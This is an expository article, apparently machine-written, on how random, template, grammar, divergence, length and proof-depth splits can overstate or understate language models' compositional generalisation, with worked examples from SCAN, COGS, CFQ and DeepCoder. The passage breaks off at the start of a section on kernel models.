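# Why held-out splits can fail to test compositional generalisation in language models

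## What a held-out split is meant to show

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle familiar parts and rules in new combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock example of someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" and so also understands "brown cat". Researchers have long disputed whether language models (neural networks that learn from text to produce more text) have this ability, and they mostly try to settle the question with held-out splits. They divide a collection of problems into two portions, train the model on one and test it on the other. A model that solves problems absent from its training has probably learned more than a list of answers, but how much more the test can show depends on how the two portions differ.

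### What a random split estimates

A held-out split divides a dataset into a training set and a test set, which is kept back from training. A random split assigns items to the two sets by chance alone, so both come from the same distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades this was the normal way to test language-processing programs. The only condition was that the test items differ from the training items.

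If p(x, y) is the probability of meeting input x with correct output y, the share of test items that a model gets wrong estimates the chance that it will get a fresh pair from p wrong. With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. More test items would reduce that error, but the estimate still wouldn't cover inputs that are missing from p or very rare in it.

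A random split also preserves patterns that run through all the data. In some well-known datasets, the model is given pairs of sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first. Hupkes and colleagues report that models could often answer from the second sentence alone, partly because negation in it was a good sign that the right label was "contradiction". This is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without the operation the test is meant to measure. The same pattern appears in both the training and test portions, so a model that has learned only the shortcut can still score well.

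Random splits can overestimate even ordinary test-time performance. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that they did so consistently across a varied set of language tasks. It recommended collecting more diverse data or, failing that, making splits deliberately hard. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, is less prescriptive. It says the choice of split depends on what the test is for, because the split determines which form of generalisation the test measures.

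### Changes of subject and changes of structure

A distribution shift occurs when test data come from a different distribution than the training data. In an ordinary shift, the task stays the same while the subject matter or style changes. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested a large group of models for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, on new passages from Wikipedia and three other sources. The average share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell by 4.6 points on Wikipedia, 5.75 on the New York Times, 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. Such drops matter to anyone who wants to run one of these models on product reviews, but they are weak evidence about composition because vocabulary, style and topic all changed at once.

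Tests of composition instead use a structural shift, in which test inputs have a form that training inputs lack. In *COGS* (2020), a benchmark by Kim and Linzen, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training set includes sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table", where "on the table" is part of the object, while the test set includes sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where it is part of the subject.

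Under a composition shift, test inputs combine known parts in pairs or sequences that never occur in training. To adapt an example from Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), a model that has seen "Who directed Inception?", and has seen "produce" in questions about other films, must answer "Who produced Inception?". Most of the COGS test works this way, putting a familiar word in a familiar grammatical slot where that word has not appeared before. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes this as little more than smart template filling and considers new structures the more thorough test. The original COGS results fit this view, since models did better on familiar words in new slots and scored at or near zero when phrases like "on the table" moved to a new grammatical role.

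In a proof-depth shift, the test problems need a different number of inference steps from the training problems. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, imagine a model that learns to prove lemmas in five to ten steps and must then prove a theorem whose shortest proof is ten times as long. They distinguish the number of steps from the length of the text, because a long row of the letter "a" can be trivial to process while a logic puzzle of a few lines can need many inferences.

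Benchmarks rarely keep to that distinction, although it is clear in principle. A deeper proof usually takes more words to write down, and its tree of inferences has a shape that no training proof had. COGS has the same problem with nested clauses. Its training sentences have at most two, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", while its test sentences have three to twelve and are therefore longer. The formulas also number their variables by word position, so the test formulas contain numbers that never appeared in training.

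Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, separated nesting from length by joining existing training examples end to end and renumbering the variables. They added up to 3,072 of these longer items to the training set, none with deeper nesting. Before the change, a small Transformer (the type of network behind present language models) had solved 0.4% of the test sentences with nested clauses. Afterwards the models handled new depths well, and Wu and colleagues attributed most of the earlier failure to length. So a split can also make a model look worse at composition than it is.

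### Why chance cannot test compositionality

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. Hupkes and colleagues point out that this principle is empty until someone specifies the parts and the rules, since even a dictionary that lists every whole sentence as a single part with its own meaning satisfies it. They therefore break the idea into narrower properties that an experiment can test. These include systematicity, which is recombining known parts, as with the brown cat, and productivity, which is handling inputs longer than any in training.

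A random split is a poor test of systematicity because it almost never holds out every instance of a combination that occurs more than a few times. Suppose two parts occur together in ten items of a dataset, and each item has a one-in-five chance of landing in the test set. The pair is new at test time only if all ten items land there, which has a probability of 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. To test a model on a new combination, whoever designs the split has to choose the combination and remove every instance of it from training.

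Lake and Baroni (2017) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in a toy language of 13 words. Each command translates into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. They trained recurrent networks, which read the command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time, and divided the commands in several ways.

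With 80% of the commands in training and a random 20% in the test, the best network got 99.8% right. One of the test commands was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The whole command was not in training, but each of its two halves occurred there 83 times. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without an "and" or "after" (whether alone or as half of a longer command) still appeared there, eight times on average.

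In Lake and Baroni's test of systematicity, the training set contained "jump" only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appeared in every construction, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". To make sure the networks learned the word, the researchers made "jump" about a tenth of all training presentations. They then tested the networks on composed commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of them right.

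They then repeated the experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the best score was 90.3%. Their explanation for the difference in scores is that the left-turn action is also part of commands like "walk left", which stayed in training, so the networks saw how it behaves among other actions. The jump action appeared in training only with the bare word "jump". Both splits held out composed commands, but only the "jump" split held out the action's use in longer sequences.

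Lake and Baroni considered the objection that the "jump" test is unfair because a network has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. To address it, they added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight added commands and to 88.4% with 32. A learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" from the other verbs should not need dozens of examples with "jump", and they concluded that the networks were generalising in some more gradual way.

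In another SCAN split, models were trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested on commands needing 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. This split also introduces more than one shift at once. For example, "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, more than any training command, and joins two constructions that never appeared together in training.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up, tested networks on new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words they already knew from other commands, and confirmed the main result. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues concluded that SCAN "does not always capture the kind of generalization that it was designed for". They also showed that models which do well on SCAN may do badly on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. The networks in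 all these experiments are long obsolete, and their scores are no guide to present language models. The SCAN splits matter here because they make it easy to see what the training data contained.

### How present models are trained

SCAN networks learned only from SCAN commands, whereas a present-day language model first learns to predict words across a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for some task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a target output for each example.

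In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tried a simple version with a right-or-wrong reward for the final output, and another with extra feedback on composition. On several benchmarks, reinforcement learning gave better compositional generalisation than supervised fine-tuning, which tended to overfit combinations that were frequent in training.

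A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It can split one long problem into several short ones, so a model that writes its steps may do very different work on the same test item than one that answers directly.

### A new item with a familiar structure

A held-out item is one that was absent from training, but its structure may still have been present. When people infer from a good score that a model can compose, they often rely on the structure having been absent too. There are at least four ways a held-out item's structure can still appear in training.

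A test item may share most of its pieces with training items, as the long SCAN command did. Splitting the data so that whole combinations are missing from the training set helps, and divergence measures quantify how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ. But *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that the field still had no standard method for testing this kind of generalisation.

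Two different sequences of operations can also compute the same function. Sorting the letters "cab" alphabetically and then moving each one forward by a letter gives "bcd", and so does moving the letters first and then sorting them. A model that has learned only the sort-first sequence can therefore answer many test items for the other order without composing anything new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026). They object that most benchmarks define an "unseen" combination by how it is written, without checking what it computes.

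In logic problems, the solution may be shorter than the label indicates. Samiei and colleagues define their shift by the shortest solution, but a generator of logic problems usually samples one proof, uses its premises as the problem and records the proof's length as the depth. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) stress in *Certify What You Plant* that a recorded depth of five, for example, shows only that five steps are enough, and not which steps every proof needs. Suppose the premises are a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, and the goal is f. Applying the implications in order takes five steps. Generators also add distractor premises, and if one of them happens to be a→e, two steps are enough, although the label is still five.

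Proofs found by machine have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an automatic theorem prover's proof by contradiction, which has a reasoning depth of 12, and then gives a direct proof of the same conclusion in 8 steps.

Pretraining exposure is the hardest of the four to check. A researcher who splits a dataset controls the fine-tuning examples and the test items, but seldom the pretraining text, which may contain the test combinations and for large models is often not public. Pruthi and colleagues note that a high score from a pretrained model could reflect either composition or prior exposure to the test combinations, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model from scratch, using networks of roughly 4 and 9 million parameters, far smaller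 than any language model in general use.

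## How structural, composition, depth and rule splits are built

Held-out splits differ in what the researcher keeps out of training. It might be a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, an output above a certain length or a whole kind of problem. The data that stays in training can make the test easier than its name suggests.

### Held-out primitives

A primitive is a basic part, such as a word or a single operation. In a held-out-primitive split, such as SCAN's "jump" split, the model sees a primitive on its own or in a few settings during training, and is then tested on it in settings where it never appeared. The training data does include those settings with other primitives, so a model tested on "jump twice" has already seen "run twice".

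Many of the test items in *COGS* work this way. Kim and Linzen put "hedgehog" in training as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and tested it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other words, such as "shark", appeared in training only in isolation. The standard version has one training example for each such case. When Kim and Linzen raised the number to 100, all three of their networks did significantly better on these items. Two splits that hold out the same combinations can therefore differ in difficulty because the primitive appears more often in one training set than in the other.

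According to Google, the primitive in the usual version of this split is very rare in training and prominent in the test. A model may then fail because it has seen too few examples of the word, regardless of how well it can combine words. Lake and Baroni guarded against this by repeating "jump" many times in training. Google also compared SCAN experiments and found that accuracy was generally lower when the basic parts had very different frequencies in training and testing.

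### Length splits

A length split trains on items up to some length and tests on longer ones. Researchers measure length in different units. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni counted the actions in the output. Google built length splits for its dataset CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which pairs 239,357 questions about films, people and companies with queries to Freebase, a public database. One split set the limit at seven conditions in the query, and another measured the length of the question. In *ExeDec*, a study of models that write short programs, Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023) counted subprograms instead of symbols to put more weight on complex combinations.

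The recipe ensures only that no training item exceeds the limit, so test items can still repeat patterns from training. Google measured this overlap on SCAN by sorting the commands into patterns, treating all verbs as the same and ignoring the differences between left and right, around and opposite, and twice and thrice. When it split SCAN by output length, every command pattern in the test set also occurred in training. For example, "walk opposite left twice" and "walk around left thrice" share a pattern, but the first takes six actions and the second takes 24, so the limit of 22 actions puts them on different sides of the split.

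A split can also change the size of an operation while keeping the text the same length. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) showed networks several lists of 20 items before and after an operation, and the networks had to apply the same operation to a new list. In training, the operation moved every item one to five places to the left, and in the test it moved them six to ten places. Another split trained networks on shifts of seven to nine places and tested them on shifts of one to three.

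A standard Transformer got every familiar shift right and every new one wrong in both splits. The lists never got longer, so text length can't explain the failures. A learner that could reuse what it knew could also have solved the new shifts, because a shift of eight is two shifts of four. The researchers' own network, which searches at test time for a sequence of learned operations, got 99% of the larger shifts and all of the smaller ones right.

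### Template splits

A template is an input or program with its names and values replaced by placeholders. In Google's example, "Who directed Movie1" and "Who directed Movie2" share the template "Who directed [movie]". To make a template split, a researcher groups the data by template and randomly assigns each whole group to training or testing. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a template split of GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography. The templates for this split come from the target programs.

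A template split ensures that no query template in the test set also occurs in training. In a random split of CFQ, 73% of the test templates also occurred in training, so a model could often reuse a whole query and change only the names.

The guarantee applies only to whole templates, so a test query with three conditions can have a new template even if training contains every pair of those conditions. Splitting by output template can also leave the same input templates in both training and test sets. When Google split CFQ by query template, about half of the question templates in the test set still occurred in training.

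### Grammar splits and COGS

A grammar is a set of rules that generates sentences or programs. In a grammar split, the researcher trains the model on the output of a restricted grammar and tests it on structures that this grammar can't produce. The words and smaller phrases in those structures still appear in training.

COVR-10, a synthetic dataset that Long and colleagues used alongside GeoQuery, has ten grammar splits. In each split, the test programs contain local structures that don't appear in the training programs. A program can be drawn as a tree, with each function above its arguments. A local structure is a small connected piece of that tree, such as a function and one of its arguments, or a function and two neighbouring arguments. Researchers have also used unseen local structures to predict which test items will be hard.

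COGS combines grammar splits with held-out primitives. Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences from one grammar and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary random test. They added 140 isolated words and 15 sentences like the one about the hedgehog to the training set. They then wrote separate grammars for 21 kinds of generalisation and sampled 1,000 test sentences for each.

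Eighteen of the 21 kinds are lexical, meaning that only the pairing of word and structure is new. Some move a noun between subject and object. Others change the verb's form, so a model trained on "The crocodile blessed William" must interpret "A muffin was blessed". In the kinds that are hardest to notice, the sentence looks ordinary but the noun has a new role in the event. For example, the training set has a cobra helping a dog, and the test set has "The cobra froze", where the cobra undergoes the event instead of causing it.

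The remaining three kinds are structural. Two of them, moving "on the table" from object to subject and nesting clauses, came up earlier. The third nests phrases, as in "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", to the same depths as the clauses, up to 2 in training and 3 to 12 in testing.

Because each kind has the same number of test sentences, a model could fail every structural item and still score 86% overall. The original networks averaged between 16% and 35% on the 21 kinds, compared with 96% to 99% on the random test.

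The few nesting items that the networks got right also show how hard it is to separate structure from output length. All of these items had nested phrases at depth 3, the smallest new depth, and outputs of at most 120 symbols, while the longest training output had 153. The networks succeeded on new depths only where the output was no longer than the longest in training, which fits the later finding by Wu and colleagues that length caused most of the failures.

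### Divergence splits and CFQ

Template and grammar splits each hold out one kind of structure, chosen in advance. Researchers at Google wanted to measure how much the combinations in training and test data differ overall, and to build splits with a given amount of difference.

Its method requires a record of how each example was made. A program generated the CFQ questions by applying rules from a set of 443, and recorded which rules it applied and how they depended on each other. The atoms are the individual rules. In the question "Did Shane Steel's brother produce and direct Revenge of the Spy?", they supply the word "brother", the verb "produce" and the pattern "[entity]'s [entity]". The compounds are combinations of atoms, such as "Shane Steel's brother" or "produce and [verb]". The rule applications in an example form a graph, and each compound is a part of it.

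Google set two requirements for a good split. Every atom in the test set should also occur in the training set, at a similar frequency, and the compounds should be distributed as differently as possible between the two sets. Matching the atoms rules out rare words and unfamiliar subject matter as explanations for a low score. Making the compounds differ requires the model to combine familiar atoms in ways that were rare or absent in training.

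To compare two distributions, Google uses the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σ_k p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

P is the distribution in training and Q the distribution in testing. For each atom or compound k, p_k is its share of the training set and q_k its share of the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different exponent for atoms and compounds:

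Atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5

Compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1

An exponent of 0.5 gives the training and test shares equal influence, which suits atoms because the aim is to match the two shares. With an exponent of 0.1, the training share matters much less as long as it is above zero. A compound that makes up 1% of training still contributes a factor of 0.01^0.1, or 0.63. Google chose the low exponent because it considered a compound's presence in training more important than its exact frequency.

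Suppose there are only three compounds, A, B and C. Their training shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and their test shares are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A and C add nothing to the coefficient, because A is missing from the test set and C is missing from the training set. B adds 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, which is about 0.794 × 0.536, or 0.43. The compound divergence is therefore about 0.57, even though half of the test mass is B, which the model saw in training.

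If B's training share were 0.1% instead of 10%, the divergence would rise to 0.73, but a compound seen in training would still make up half of the test mass. So a divergence of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the test compounds are new.

The calculation also weights each compound, because small compounds often occur inside larger ones and counting both would count the same fact twice. A small compound that nearly always appears inside the same larger one gets a weight close to zero.

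Google's algorithm builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding examples to each in turn. At each step it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Random choices lead to different splits with the same divergence. For its hardest splits, Google kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7 on CFQ.

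Google then measured older types of split on the same scale. In the table, a "shared query template" is one that occurs in both the training and test sets.

| Split of CFQ | Compound divergence | Test query templates shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 73% |
| By query length | 0.176 | 0% |
| By question length | 0.062 | 29% |
| By query template | 0.008 | 0% |
| By question template | 0.005 | 64% |
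| Maximum divergence (three splits) | 0.694 to 0.713 | 2% to 8% |

By this measure, the query-template split is almost the same as a random split. It removes every test query template from training, but the combinations inside those templates are about as common in training as in the test. In the maximum-divergence splits, the frequencies of combinations differ far more between training and test, although a few whole templates appear in both.

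In 2019, Google trained three types of network from scratch on about 96,000 CFQ questions. Their average accuracy was 97.4% to 98.5% on a random split and 14.9% to 18.9% on the maximum-divergence splits. Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. This is good evidence that compound divergence captures something that was hard for these networks.

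However, splits with the same divergence can be easy on one dataset and hard on another. On SCAN, the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ it did not. Length also had some effect of its own, since accuracy on the split by query length was lower than its divergence would predict. Even in the maximum-divergence splits, the average training query was only 73% to 84% as long as the average test query.

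Google also recommended tuning a model's settings on a random split. It warned that tuning on validation data with the same divergence as the test set leaks information about the test and may produce a model suited to one particular shift.

*COGS* objects that a divergence split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. The algorithm separates whichever compounds raise the total divergence, and a given compound may end up on both sides because separating others was enough to reach the target. A researcher can name the structure that training lacks in a grammar split, but a divergence split only gives an overall measure of how different the two sets are, so the researcher has to inspect the compounds to find out what is new in a particular test item.

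A split can also control how close each test item may be to its nearest training item. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* does this for images using a number called the compositional similarity index. Suppose images vary in size, shape and colour, and one test image shows a small blue cube. With an index of 2, some training image matches it in two attributes, so the model may have seen small cubes in other colours. It could then have learned "small cube" as a single unit and only need to add the colour. With an index of 1, the nearest training image may match in just one attribute, so the model can't rely on having learned a pair like "small cube".

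The researchers trained more than 5,000 vision models and found that accuracy mostly rose with the index, even though they kept the amount and variety of training data fixed. Earlier studies had used different values of the index, some at each end of the range, but reported their results as compositional generalisation, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Divergence splits of natural text

Unlike SCAN, COGS and CFQ, most text isn't generated from known rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted divergence splits to non-synthetic datasets, including GeoQuery. The adaptation swaps examples between training and testing to raise compound divergence, and it relaxes the condition on atoms, requiring only that each one appear in training at least once. Training therefore includes every symbol the model needs to produce, but an atom could still be rare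 in training and common in testing.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023), in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, applied Google's formula to Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They sampled 300,000 English sentences of up to 30 words and trained Transformers to translate them into German, French, Greek or Finnish. A parser identified the grammatical relations between the English words. The atoms were these relations and the dictionary forms of words, and each compound consisted of two words and the relation between them. The sentence "This seems to me to be a workable solution" contains the compound in which "workable" modifies "solution".

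Random splits of Europarl had compound divergences of 0.52 to 0.60, compared with 0.000 for CFQ, where a divergence of 0.5 has to be constructed deliberately. Natural text has many rare words and even more rare pairs of words, so a random split leaves many pairs on only one side. The random Europarl splits also matched atoms less closely than any of Google's CFQ splits.

Moisio and colleagues then used a sorting algorithm like Google's to make splits with a compound divergence of 1.0 and an atom divergence of at most 0.002. In principle, a compound divergence of 1.0 means that training and testing have no compounds in common. But to keep the calculation manageable, the researchers left out the 200 most frequent words and those that occurred fewer than ten times, which left about 8,000 atoms and 400,000 types of compound. A test sentence can therefore still contain pairs seen in training,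 such as a noun with "the". The calculation also did not cover longer combinations, such as the arrangement of clauses in a sentence.

The effect on translation was modest. Translations were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. Compared with splits that had a compound divergence of 0.1, the score fell from 54.2 to 50.1 for German and from 50.5 to 48.3 for Finnish. Sentence lengths were nearly the same in both kinds of split, so they don't explain the drop. CFQ accuracy gives no credit for a query that is almost right, while the translation score gives partial credit, and the Europarl test sentences contain many familiar pairs. The much larger drop on CFQ therefore doesn't show that translation needs less composition.

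Moisio and colleagues say they have not conclusively shown that their benchmark measures compositional generalisation. They also note that the method requires control of the training data, which makes it hard to apply to a model someone else has pretrained.

### Five splits of short programs

Shi and colleagues designed five splits for programs and applied them to DeepCoder, a small language for manipulating lists of integers. The model is given example inputs and outputs and must write a program that turns each input into its output. Each line of a program applies one operation. For example, a two-line program that squares every number and then sorts the results turns [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25].

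For two of the splits, the researchers divided the operations into groups. The basic group contains simple list operations, such as Sort and Reverse, and Map, which applies a function to every number in a list. The higher-order group contains the other operations that take a function, such as Filter, which keeps the numbers that meet a condition, and Scanl1, which combines each number with the result so far. With addition, Scanl1 gives a running total. Macfarlane and colleagues used the same splits in 2026.

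| Split | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Length-Generalization | One to four lines | Five lines |
| Compose-Different-Concepts | Operations from only one group in each program | Operations from both groups |
| Switch-Concept-Order | Basic operations, then higher-order operations | Higher-order operations, then basic operations |
| Compose-New-Operation | Scanl1 alone in a quarter of the tasks, and longer programs without it | Scanl1 together with other operations |
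| Add-Operation-Functionality | Scanl1 only with subtraction and minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication and maximum |

Compose-New-Operation is a held-out-primitive split, much like SCAN's "jump" split. Compose-Different-Concepts removes every training program that mixes the groups, so any pairing across groups is new, but all pairings within a group may remain. Add-Operation-Functionality requires the model to extend an operation by analogy with others, which is a different skill from combining operations whose behaviour it has already learned.

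*Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) specifies that in Switch-Concept-Order, the first half of each training program uses basic operations and the second half uses higher-order ones. The test programs reverse that order, so the written sequence is new, but a test program may still compute the same function as a training program. For example, a training program might sort a list and then keep the positive numbers. The reversed program keeps the positive numbers and then sorts them, which gives the same output for every list, a case of composition equivalence.

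Such a pair matters even more when the model must write a program than when it must carry out a given sequence, because Shi and colleagues count a program as correct if it reproduces all the example outputs. A model can therefore solve the reversed task with the program it learned in training, unless the test's creators remove such tasks.

### Depth cut-offs for proofs

Logic problems usually come from a generator that builds the proof first. It picks a conclusion and a rule that could produce it, and the premises of that rule become new conclusions to prove. After repeating this a chosen number of times, it presents whatever remains unproved as the given facts. It may then add distractors, and it labels the problem with the proof's depth. To create a proof-depth shift, a researcher might train a model on problems labelled 1 to 3 and test it on problems labelled 4 and above.

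The cut-off ensures that no training problem has a label above 3. Training still includes all of the inference rules, and it may include large parts of the test proofs. For instance, a five-step chain that begins with "the parcel is late" might share its first three steps with a training problem, so only the last two are new. A random generator with few names and rules can produce such overlaps often. The label can also be too high, as in the earlier example where a distractor shortened a five-step proof to two steps.

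Researchers also have to decide how to measure depth. Suppose a proof combines eight facts in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and finally combines the last two. It has seven steps, but the longest chain from a fact to the conclusion has only three. If the cut-off is based on total steps, the "deeper" proofs in the test set might be wider than the training proofs without having longer chains. If it is based on the longest chain, two problems on the same side of the cut-off can need very different numbers of steps.

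A researcher can separate depth from length by adding distractors to shallow problems until they are as long as deep ones. The distractors then need checking, because each one could allow an unintended short proof.

### Two meanings of a held-out rule family

A "held-out rule family" can refer to very different splits, because the researcher may have withheld either an inference rule or a problem generator from training.

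A rule split keeps an inference rule out of all recorded training proofs. For example, the training problems might use the rules "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" and "P or Q; not P; therefore Q", while the researcher withholds "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P". A test problem might state that the light is on if the shop is open, and that the light is off. The model must conclude that the shop is closed.

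However, the model may be able to reach the conclusion with rules it already has. If training also includes the step from "if P then Q" to "not P or Q", the model can rewrite the first statement as "the shop is closed or the light is on". The light is off, so by the "or" rule the shop is closed. The test problem then needs a new combination of known rules, so a good score could reflect composition.

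If no such route exists, the withheld rule is a new atom. The split then breaks Google's requirement that every atom in the test set occur in training, and a failure is weak evidence about whether the model can combine what it knows. To interpret the score, a researcher needs to know which situation applies, and that depends on all the rules available in training.

A split can also withhold every problem from one generator. For example, a set of arithmetic problems might come from several generators, each with its own kind of story. One training generator produces problems like "A school has 4 crates of 12 apples and 5 loose apples. How many apples does it have?" The withheld generator produces problems like "Three buses carry 40 passengers each, and 6 people walk. How many people make the trip?" No bus problem appears in training, but both kinds of problem require multiplying two numbers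 and adding a third.

A good score on the bus problems would show that the model can handle a new story and new wording, but not that it can combine operations in a new way. Another withheld generator might produce problems about how many buses a group needs, which require rounding up after a division. If no training generator uses rounding, these problems contain a new operation as well as a new story. A researcher can't tell the two cases apart by the generators' names, but can do so by replacing the numbers in each solution with placeholders and checking which of the resulting templates also occur in training.

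## Theory: what a training set can and cannot determine

A training set doesn't by itself determine the answer for any input outside it. Suppose a learner has seen that "walk twice" means two walks and "run twice" means two runs. A rule that doubles every verb fits these examples, but so does a rule that doubles walking and running and triples everything else. The learner's biases have to favour one rule over the other, so a held-out score depends on those biases as well as on the data. When Kim and Linzen introduced *COGS*, they acknowledged that a model could fill the gaps in their training set in many systematic ways, and they expected it to follow the principles that guide human speakers.

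Some of these preferences come from the design of the network. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27 pairs of Transformers from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The models in each pair had the same size, shape and training data. One used absolute position encoding, which gives each place in the text its own code, and the other used a relative encoding, in which only the distance between two symbols matters. The relative encoding did better in 25 of the pairs. In one pair of large models the scores were 54% and 42%.

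Any theory of what training data determine therefore has to assume something about the learner. The theories below make very different assumptions, which affect how much we can conclude from each about large language models.

### Swapping fragments that behave alike

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that can only swap input fragments that behaved alike in training. The theory applies to fixed-length inputs and single-symbol outputs. Two fragments count as interchangeable if they share at least k contexts in the training data and both give the same output in each one. A new input is covered if it can be reached from a training input through a chain of such swaps.

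As an example, imagine a depot that uses two lookup tables. One gives the van for a parcel's town and size, and the other gives the driver for that van on a given day. The learner never sees the vans, only these three records:

| Town and size | Day | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, small | Monday | Ann |
| York, large | Monday | Ann |
| Leeds, small | Tuesday | Bob |

Suppose a learner must predict who delivers a large York parcel on Tuesday. In the training set, "Leeds, small" and "York, large" share one context, Monday, and have the same driver there. If one shared context is enough to treat them as interchangeable (k = 1), the learner can answer Bob, who delivers small Leeds parcels on Tuesday. If two are needed (k = 2), the training set does not cover the answer.

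Suppose the York record were for Wednesday instead of Monday. The two fragments would then share no context, and the Tuesday question would be outside the coverage even at k = 1. Both lookups the question needs would still occur in training, because the York record uses York's van and the Leeds record uses that van on a Tuesday. A split can therefore hold out only a combination of lookups and still leave this learner unable to answer.

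When k is low, a coincidence can mislead the learner. If small Hull parcels travel in a different van that Ann also happens to drive on Mondays, one Monday record makes Hull look interchangeable with Leeds. The learner would then name Bob for Hull on Tuesday, regardless of who drives that van. Requiring more shared contexts makes such coincidences less likely, but it takes more data.

Chang and colleagues tested the theory on two-step lookups with 50 symbols. They filled the tables at random so that the networks had no other regularity to use. With 5,000 training examples, every test item that combined two familiar lookups was already covered at k = 1. But the accuracy of a small Transformer trained on 10,000 examples depended strongly on how many contexts supported the swap. It learned well-supported items much sooner, and its accuracy on the others was still lower after very long training.

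Reported accuracy was also about 1 in 50, which is chance, on items that needed a lookup missing from training. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the link between accuracy and the number of shared contexts, because no learner could infer a missing entry in a random table.

The theory also predicts that, with n symbols, a learner needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples to cover every new combination of familiar lookups, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues measured exponents of 2.13 to 2.28 in models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so doubling the number of symbols required between four and five times as much data. Larger models did not need noticeably less data. For three-step lookups, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76 when the models also learned to write out the intermediate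 results.

In some tasks, few parts of the input can be swapped without changing the output. If the depot's driver depends on the parcel's size as well as the van, a small Leeds parcel and a large York parcel are no longer interchangeable, even in the same van. On a task with this structure, models trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations fell short of full accuracy. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. Writing out the intermediate result helped but did not remove the problem.

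Under the theory, a model could not pass SCAN's "jump" test by swapping interchangeable parts. "Jump" and "walk" give different outputs in every context they share, so they never count as interchangeable, and no swap leads from "walk twice" to "jump twice". (SCAN's outputs are longer than one symbol, but the reasoning is the same.) A model that passes the test must be generalising in some other way. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model might learn a general property of an operation, such as that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, or might reuse one operation at several steps.

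Their random tables ruled out both, whereas language and arithmetic offer many chances for each. For a large pretrained Transformer, coverage therefore describes what swapping alone can achieve, and the model may do better. Coverage would also be hard to compute, because the training data would have to include the pretraining text. The theory is also limited to new inputs to a fixed task, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, whereas their own work on composition equivalence is about new tasks.

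### Adding up familiar combinations

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) studies kernel models. A kernel model measures how similar a new input is to every training input, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results. Kernel models are much simpler than today's networks, but under certain conditions they closely approximate how a neural network learns.

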